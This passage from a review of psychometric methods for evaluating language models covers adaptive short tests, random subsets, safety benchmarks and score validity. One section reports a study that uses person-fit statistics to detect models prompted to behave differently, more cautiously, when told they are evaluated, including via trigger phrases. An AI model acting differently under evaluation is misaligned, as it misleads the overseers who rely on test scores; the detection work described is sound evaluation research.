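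The random choice of items in ATLAS spreads the testing over more of the pool. Any two models shared 11% to 23% of their items on average. This small overlap makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also makes comparisons between two models depend heavily on the item properties being right.

### Testing models during training

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on six language models during training. Each model had between 61 and 94 checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages. The researchers calibrated six benchmarks separately, using published results from 102 other models, and left out close relatives of the six test models.

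Besides varying the length of the test, they measured its validity, noise and saturation. To measure validity, they ranked the checkpoints on one benchmark and checked how far the ranks were from those on another benchmark of the same ability. To measure noise, they added up all the rises and falls in a model's score over training and divided the sum by its net change. A model that improved steadily would score about 1. A saturated benchmark no longer registers a model's progress, so to measure saturation they calculated the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. The table compares validity and noise with those of other short tests of the same length, with lower values better:

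| Other method | Items per benchmark | Rank distance, other method | Rank distance, Fluid | Noise, other method | Noise, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points (grouping similar items) | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Fluid Benchmarking was much less noisy than metabench but barely more valid. This fits the researchers' analysis, in which they attribute the improvement in validity to latent scores and the reduction in noise to adaptive selection. Fluid Benchmarking's scores also tracked training progress more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for metabench and 0.69 for tinyBenchmarks.

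Adaptive testing is well suited to tracking a model during training, because the model starts out barely better than chance and ends up far more capable, and no short fixed test can suit every stage. It should help less when comparing finished models of similar strength, since the prompts in a fixed test can be chosen to suit their level.

### What ATLAS saves on finished models

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on finished models, with far more data for calibration. To make the 3PL fit manageable, they split each benchmark into groups of at least 100 items, calibrated each group separately, and linked the groups through the models, all of which had answered every item. They then compared scores from short tests with scores from the full set of calibrated items. The table shows average errors when ATLAS aimed for a standard error of 0.1:

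| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Latent-score error, ATLAS | Latent-score error, 100 random items | Pass-rate error, ATLAS | Pass-rate error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

ATLAS needed about half as many items, but its advantage in accuracy mostly disappears when error is measured in the pass rate instead of the latent score. On WinoGrande, every method tested had a pass-rate error between 4.8 and 5.4 points, whether it used 32 items or 133. The shared conversion from latent scores back to pass rates probably causes much of that error, so better item selection cannot remove it.

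The fixed tests were less consistent. On GSM8K, the main version of metabench had a smaller latent-score error than ATLAS (0.103 versus 0.150), but it used 237 items and ATLAS used 70. On HellaSwag, its error was 0.514, more than three times that of ATLAS.

ATLAS also seems to overstate its precision. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, or about 2.4 from each of 41 items. Even without guessing, that takes discriminations above 3. If the standard error were 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag it was 0.157. Overestimated discriminations could explain the gap. A few models that hit the 500-item limit before reaching the target precision may also have contributed.

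### Short tests of safety behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three latent scores: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. In 20 random splits, they chose the items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. The random tests they used for comparison had the same length and the same mix of benchmarks, and the researchers converted both kinds of test to full scores in the same way:

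| Latent score | Typical error, chosen items | Typical error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items clearly helped with the first two scores but hardly at all with contextual harm. Separate tests for each benchmark also worked better than a single pooled test of the same total length. Pooling lowered the rank correlation for TruthfulQA from 0.73 to 0.60.

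Adaptive tests of single benchmarks could be even shorter. About ten items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The error in the estimated scores was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

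Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks and looked for the shortest test whose ranking correlated at 0.90 with the full ranking:

| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
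| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it saved at least 80% of the items, and on AIR-Bench it saved 99.9%. On HarmBench, though, random items did slightly better, so the saving did not come from adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached 0.90, while 3,000 adaptively chosen items reached only 0.82.

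SafetyBench had results from only 29 models. The researchers held out ten for testing, which left 19 to estimate the discriminations of more than 11,000 items. With so few models, many of the highest estimates are high by chance, and an adaptive test picks the items with the highest estimates. A fixed test that drew equally on four bands of difficulty reached 0.91 with 3,000 items, which suggests that the adaptive test did poorly partly because it relied too much on a few kinds of item. WMDP had equally few models but did not have this problem, so the small number of models is probably not the whole explanation.

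### Predicting results on tasks a model has not attempted

In the tests so far, the goal was to reproduce a model's score on a full benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues set a harder goal with their WILD dataset. A new model answers a few items from 16 tasks, and the method has to predict its pass rates on 112 other tasks. The researchers repeated this with 20 random splits, each with 55 models for calibration and ten for testing.

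Their IRT model gives each AI model a general ability, which affects all items, and two more specific ones, which affect items to different degrees. The researchers chose the item that would most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions for the 112 tasks, a rule statisticians call V-optimality. Fisher information for a single score would not have been enough, because an item may be informative about an ability that hardly matters for those tasks.

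With 16 adaptively chosen items, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and with 128 items by less than 6. Some of this error is unavoidable because the researchers measured each true pass rate on 128 items. For a model that passes 70% of them, chance alone produces an average error of about 3 points.

They compared the method with several simpler ones:

- Predicting a new model's result from the average of the calibration models on each task. This uses none of the new model's replies to other tasks, so it cannot improve as the test gets longer.
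- An ordinary 2PL with items chosen by Fisher information. When the researchers chose the items in advance, it did about as well as their own method up to 32 items.
- A separate regression for each task, which predicts the pass rate directly from the replies. With items chosen in advance, it overtook the IRT method at 1,024 items.
- Random selection, equal numbers from every task, and grouping similar items. With about 64 items, the alternatives to random selection did no better than random.

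A single factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance in WILD, which helps explain how 16 items can provide information about performance on 112 tasks. The tasks are also new only to the model being tested. The 55 calibration models had already answered every item in them, so the method already had an estimate of each item's difficulty. It could not have predicted results on a benchmark that no model had attempted.

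The number of items can also be misleading about cost. For GPT-4o, an average item from one table-reading task costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question on world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's value by its expected number of tokens, which reduced the tokens needed to get within 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing just the cheapest items did much worse.

### Why random subsets sometimes do as well

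Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, compared methods for shortening tests on 70 benchmarks. They kept between 2% and 50% of the items and measured the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points:

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
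| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| BestRand (their own method) | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

Random selection was slightly better on average than tinyBenchmarks, which needs an IRT fit. Its weakness is that it occasionally produces a large error. If a random subset happens to be harder than the full benchmark, nearly all models score too low on it. Ling and colleagues give the standard deviation of this shared shift as:

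s = c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

N is the number of items in the benchmark, k the number kept and M the number of models. σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. Suppose an evaluator keeps 100 of 1,000 items and tests 100 models, with σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.4. Then s, the standard deviation of the shift in the average score, is about 2.7 percentage points, so one subset in 20 will shift the average by more than 5.3 points. Testing more models barely reduces s, because ρ does not shrink as M grows.

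BestRand reduces this risk by choosing from many random subsets. The evaluator runs a few inexpensive models on a larger sample of items, then keeps the subset on which their scores are closest to their scores on the whole sample. This doesn't require fitting an IRT model. BestRand had about half the risk of large errors that competing methods had.

These results conflict with the successes of adaptive testing less than they seem to. Ling and colleagues measured pass rates, which a random sample estimates without bias. The most informative items are unrepresentative by design, so a method that uses them has to convert its result back to a pass rate through the IRT fit. ATLAS lost most of its accuracy advantage in this conversion. The comparison also covered only fixed subsets, so it isn't evidence against Fluid Benchmarking or ATLAS, which choose items adaptively.

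In both safety studies, careful selection helped most in tests of ten or twenty items and much less in tests of fifty or more. Keeping 10% of a 1,000-item benchmark still leaves 100 items, well above the range where selection helped most. A pool has a limited number of steep items at a given level, and a larger random sample will include some of them anyway.

The two safety studies still had different results on HarmBench. Ten adaptive items beat ten random ones in one study but had no advantage in the other. The study that found a benefit had more than twice as many models and judged the tests mainly by the error in the score, while the other used only the ranking. An error that shifts every model's score equally makes the scores less accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so random items look better when tests are judged only by ranking.

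Adaptive selection is probably worth the extra effort if the pool is well calibrated and the evaluator can run only 10 to 30 items per model. If the evaluator can run a hundred or more and mainly wants pass rates, a random subset checked as in BestRand is simpler and relies on fewer assumptions.

### What a short test can miss

A rank correlation of 0.90 still allows many small ranking errors. Spagliardi and colleagues calculated the correlation on ten models at a time. If every model swapped places with its neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation would still be 0.94. A test that meets the 0.90 standard can separate strong models from weak ones but may be useless for choosing between two models of similar ability. With a standard error of 0.3 logits for each model, two scores have to differ by about 0.8 logits before the difference is statistically significant.

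Most of these studies also split a single collection of models at random, so the models they tested were much like those used for calibration. Li and colleagues ran a harder test on ARC, calibrating the items on models released before May 2024 and testing the method on later models. The average error in the latent score was 0.126, up from 0.084 with a random split, and the error in the pass rate rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Evaluators nearly always want to test models newer than the ones they calibrated on, so the larger errors are more realistic.

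Overestimated discriminations also make a short test look more precise than it is. If its items lost a third of their apparent discrimination, as the steepest AdvBench items did, the true standard error would be about 1.5 times the reported one. Choosing items with one group of models and re-estimating the items' properties with another would remove most of this bias.

For safety testing, the most serious problem is that short tests miss rare failures. Suppose a model has lost its safeguards for one kind of weapon, and 10 of the 1,000 prompts in a benchmark ask about that weapon. A random test of 25 prompts has a 78% chance of including none of the ten. Selecting prompts by information makes this worse. If other models refuse these requests 99% of the time, a prompt with a = 1 provides only 0.01 units of information, so almost any other prompt will be selected first. ATLAS removes items with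 a pass rate above 95% before the test begins. An evaluator should therefore run all of the most critical prompts alongside any short test, and report each failure separately instead of including it in a latent score.

Spagliardi and colleagues used about 467,000 replies from 82 models for calibration on AIR-Bench. Testing each new model then takes nearly 5,700 fewer replies, so an evaluator who had to collect the calibration data from scratch would break even only after testing another 82 models. The researchers recommend the method for expensive benchmarks that evaluators use repeatedly, and suggest running the full benchmark for one-off evaluations.

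## Judging whether a reported score can be trusted

Most people who use a score did not choose the prompts or fit the scale. A hospital comparing two models may see only that one has a latent score of 0.8 for medical knowledge and the other 0.5. Before relying on those numbers, it needs to know whether each model's replies fit the scale, whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, and whether the scale measures medical knowledge.

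### Whether a model's replies fit the scale

A latent score describes a model well only if the model mostly passes items below its level and mostly fails items above it. Under the Rasch model, an AI model with a latent score of 0 has an 88% chance of passing an item of difficulty −2 and a 12% chance of passing one of difficulty +2. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 78% chance that it passes only the easy item and a 1.4% chance that it passes only the hard one. Both patterns give the same latent score because each contains one pass, but the second is about 55 times less likely.

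Psychometricians call this kind of check *person-fit*. A common statistic, l_z, compares the log-likelihood of a model's replies with the value expected at its latent score:

l_z = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation of the log-likelihood

A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable. Here are three models that each attempted ten items of difficulty −2 and ten of difficulty +2:

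| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Latent score | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | −3.9 |

All three have a pass rate of 50%, so a reader who sees only the pass rate or the latent score can't tell them apart.

It is tempting to treat l_z as a standard normal variable and flag any model below −1.64, which should flag 5% of ordinary models. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains why this flags too few. As with Q3, the latent score comes from the same replies, so l_z varies less than a normal curve predicts. With w = θ − b for each item, the corrected variance of the log-likelihood under the Rasch model is:

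Σ w²P(1 − P) − [Σ wP(1 − P)]² / Σ P(1 − P)

In the table above, the easy and hard items balance, so the second term is zero. But if a model of ability 0 attempts ten items of difficulty −2 and ten of difficulty 0, the variance falls from 4.2 to 3.0. The uncorrected cut-off would then flag about 2.5% of ordinary models instead of 5%. The infit and outfit statistics that Rasch software often reports are from the same family and have the same problem.

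A poor fit may mean that the model saw some of the hard items in training, or that it is unusually weak in one subject. The evaluator has to read the surprising replies to find the cause.

### Auditing a single model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for models that behave differently during a test. Deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, lowers the score on a capability test, but in this study it made models look more cautious than usual. The researchers told models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible, then ran them on 196 HarmBench items. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for one category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

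The researchers chose a cut-off that would wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. This cut-off was −0.87, compared with −1.28 under a normal curve. Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs in which the change affected one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the change affected every item, because a model that is stricter everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model.

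To catch those runs, the researchers compared each model's latent score on a 40-item test with its earlier score. The median shift was 1.69 logits, and this check flagged 84% of the runs. Flagging a run when either check was positive caught 94% to 97% of them in all three conditions. The combined false-alarm rate is at least 10% and probably higher, since each check adds its own false alarms.

These detection rates are uncertain. Each person-fit rate comes from about 30 runs, so the 90% rate has a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 97%. More importantly, the researchers created every case with a prompt, and they acknowledge that a model trained to behave differently under evaluation could be harder to catch.

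Even with these rates, most flags would be false alarms if sandbagging were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models change their behaviour selectively. Person-fit would flag about 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 ordinary models. A flag therefore justifies examining a model more closely, but it doesn't prove deception.

A company can change the model behind an online service without changing the name, and an old score then no longer applies. The same study tested whether such swaps could be detected. For 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test on at least one of the eight benchmarks could tell the two models apart. In the other 41 pairs, the two models had similar latent scores on every benchmark, but their results still differed on a median of 1,052 individual items.

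Comparing results item by item can identify a model even when its scores look ordinary. The researchers collected new replies to 500 items from 16 services and matched them to stored replies, which identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model under different names.

A model's results can also differ from one run to the next, so the auditor needs to know how much they normally vary. When the researchers repeated the same items, the median disagreement was 2.8% with one scoring method and 25% with another. One service's results on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while resampling would account for only 2.0%. Either the model or the way the company ran it had probably changed, but the replies alone can't show which.

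### Whether a difference between two models is real

If the hospital's two scores each have a standard error of 0.15, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.21. The gap of 0.3 is only 1.4 times that, so the two models could easily be equally good.

When both models have attempted the same items, a paired comparison is usually more sensitive. Suppose models A and B attempt 1,000 items:

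| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 700 | 70 |
| A fails | 40 | 190 |

Model A passes 77% of the items and model B passes 74%. If the evaluator treats the two pass rates as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points and could be chance. But the models' results differed on 110 items, of which only A passed 70 and only B passed 40. McNemar's test divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their total, which gives (70 − 40)/√110, or 2.9. If the models were equally good, each would pass about half of the 110 items, and a gap this large would occur less than once in a hundred comparisons.

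Shao and colleagues counted mismatched pairs in the same way to test whether models left a questionnaire item unanswered more often in Chinese or in English.

A reader who has only the two models' pass rates has to use the larger, unpaired standard error. This is usually cautious because models tend to pass and fail the same items, but not if the items come in groups, in which case the reader needs grouped standard errors.

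### Whether a new version has changed

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same average but pass different items. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, studied this in April 2026 with the reliable-change index, which Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991 for deciding whether a patient has improved during therapy. Cacioli treated each item as a patient and ran it ten times on each version:

index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

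SD is the standard deviation of the pass rates across items, and r is their reliability, estimated by comparing one half of the runs with the other. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Qwen 3 scored 47.7% on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, up from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5. By this index, Qwen 3 did better on 306 items and worse on 254, with no reliable change on the other 1,440. Among law items, more got worse than improved, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average might have got worse results. Cacioli also compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, but the paper gives two different counts of changed items for that pair, 591 and 426.

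The index uses one standard error for all items, which makes it too lenient for items of medium difficulty. For the Qwen pair, a change of two passes in ten runs was enough to count as reliable, but if an item's true pass rate is 50% in both versions, the two counts will differ by at least two about half the time. The standard error is so small because most items passed every time or failed every time and had almost no random variation. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification but reports that using separate errors for different difficulty levels flagged even more items, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

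A shuffling test in the paper seems to check whether gains outnumber losses rather than whether the changes exceed noise. After shuffling the version labels, Cacioli found that more than 299 improvements would be unusual, which is also about the 5% threshold for the number of heads in 560 coin tosses.

Most of the Qwen changes are still too large to be chance. Of the 560 flagged items, 84% changed by at least four passes out of ten, and the median change was nine. To avoid the problem with smaller changes, an evaluator can test each item's two counts and correct for the number of items tested. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02 for a rise from two passes in ten to eight, and 0.66 for a rise from four to six.

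In the Llama comparison, single runs at temperature 0 missed 42% of the items that the index counted as changed. A quarter of the items that flipped between single runs showed no reliable change over ten runs.

### How far scores move between releases

Organisations often keep quoting a score after the developer has released a new version of the model. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice in July 2026 by running three successive versions each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on 200 items from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using three prompt templates.

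Across 40 comparisons between adjacent versions, the scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, counting rises and falls alike, and nearly half of the changes were falls. Because falls count as positive, the average would be above zero even with no real change. When the researchers simulated that case, the average was 2.2 points.

Fan and colleagues do not call this a significance test, because their simulation treated all replies as independent. But the versions answered the same items, which reduces the random movement, and each version answered them under three templates, which can increase it because those replies are related. They could not calculate the combined effect because they had saved only totals, not the result on each item.

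The templates alone could not explain the result. In the worst case, all three templates would give identical results, so each score would be based on 200 independent replies instead of 600. The expected movement would rise by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, which is still less than half the movement the researchers observed.

The models' behaviour may have changed less than their scores. The researchers limited replies to 64 tokens, and one template asked for reasoning before the answer, so a wordier new version may have been cut off before answering. This could have contributed to some of the larger falls, such as Qwen's drop from 51.3% to 24.7% on TruthfulQA between versions 2 and 2.5. The study also covered only open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and four of its five benchmarks were non-standard versions. Its advice that evaluators retest each substantially new release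 is still sound.

### Whether the score measures what its name suggests

A score can be precise, stable and well fitted but still not measure the trait it is named for. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how this can happen with questionnaires. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to human personality tests predicted their behaviour poorly, but those tests might have asked about the wrong traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

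The answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales were excellent by the usual internal standards. Items on the same scale were highly consistent (reliability of at least 0.93), and the same scales appeared when Contreras analysed each half of the runs separately.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same models. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three judge models rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

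| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Because the human ratings are noisy, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of only 0.55 to 0.78 with them, depending on the scale. The actual average was 0.09. The questionnaire failed most clearly on guardedness, where people and judge models agreed best with each other but the models' own descriptions did not match. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

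Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models its correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70, and the behavioural ratings came from only 20 requests. The questionnaire's format also affected the answers, since direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models. The gap between the questionnaire answers and the behavioural ratings may therefore partly reflect the difference between answering a survey and answering a user.

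Whether a self-report scale appears to work can also depend on whose ratings it is checked against. On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so an evaluator who had checked only against judge models would have thought the scale worked. The difference between the correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), so it suggests a bias but does not establish one.

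### What MMLU's average reflects

Capability scores can also have misleading names. The September 2026 audit *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* argues that the MMLU average mainly reflects factual recall rather than reasoning, because 77.55% of the questions are outside STEM.

The audit fitted separate latent scores for STEM and non-STEM questions to the replies of 1,000 open models, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.965. Using both scores predicted hidden replies better than using one, but for most models the two give nearly the same information. The correlation may be lower among the strongest models, because the full set ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters and such a wide range tends to raise it.

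Choosing models by their overall score also seems to do less practical harm than the STEM results first suggest. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 22% were not among the 50 best on STEM questions. But the STEM part has only 3,153 questions, and the figure was 14.4% for random sets of that many questions and 22.4% for random groups of whole subjects. Choosing by the overall score is therefore no worse for STEM than for a typical group of subjects of that size.

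The claim that MMLU measures recall instead of reasoning rests on even weaker evidence. The audit tested whether features of a question's text, such as the density of names or the depth of its logical structure, affect difficulty differently in STEM and other subjects. The strictest joint test gave a p-value of 0.060, and only the density of names had a clearly different effect on its own. STEM is also a rough stand-in for reasoning, since biology questions often test recall and formal logic is counted as non-STEM. The results don't establish the claim, but they do support reporting STEM scores separately, especially for models trained to reason, some of which did much better on STEM than expected from their overall scores.

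### Predicting new behaviour

The best evidence that a score measures what it is named for is that it predicts something the evaluator did not use to calculate it. If a scale measures medical competence, models with higher scores should do better on medical work that wasn't in the pool.

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 1,100 medical exam questions in 11 topics. They first removed questions that were weakly related to the rest of their topic, which left 645, and calibrated these on 57 of the models. They then estimated the other models' latent scores from 80% of the questions and used those scores to predict their replies to the rest. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time.

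A prediction accuracy figure needs a baseline. If models answer 80% of the questions correctly, someone who always predicts a correct answer will be right 80% of the time. Predicting results on more questions from the same exams also doesn't show that the score is related to performance in medical work.

The researchers compared their ranking with those from outside evaluations. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, was 0.59 with a public ranking of models based on people's preferences on medical questions and 0.55 with a medical safety test. For summarising clinical notes it was −0.28, which could be chance, since only 14 models were compared. The score seems to partly reflect how well models answer medical questions, but a hospital that wants a model to summarise its notes should test models on that task.

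Luo and colleagues also report that latent scores predicted the outside rankings better than plain accuracy in four of six comparisons and tied in the other two, but the margins were tiny. On a test of open-ended questions with 12 models, tau was 0.485 for latent scores and 0.455 for accuracy. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the difference amounts to one pair in a different order.

A strong test of this kind uses models from outside the calibration set and a kind of task from outside the pool, as the predictions on WILD partly did. The evaluator should say beforehand what the score ought to predict, and compare its predictions with those from a simpler measure, such as the raw pass rate or the model's size. A score for behaviour should predict what models do in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that reproducing a full safety benchmark's results from a short test doesn't show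 that the benchmark predicts safety after release.

### What a report should state

| | What to state | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Sources and number of items, which reply scores 1, and which items the evaluator removed | One average combines items that reward opposite behaviour |
| Conditions | Exact model version, dates, prompts, settings, tools, number of runs, and the scorer's error rates for each model | The score belongs to an earlier version |
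| Calibration models | Names, number, families and range of scores | The new model lies far outside the range |
| Anchors | The items or models that fix the scale, the date of the fit, and the latest check for leaks or drift | Two reports use the same name for different scales |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for each score and each difference, allowing for grouped items and uncertain item properties | The report ranks models with overlapping margins |
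| Checks | Tests of the three assumptions, each model's person-fit, and predictions of behaviour outside the pool | The only evidence is a good fit to the original replies |
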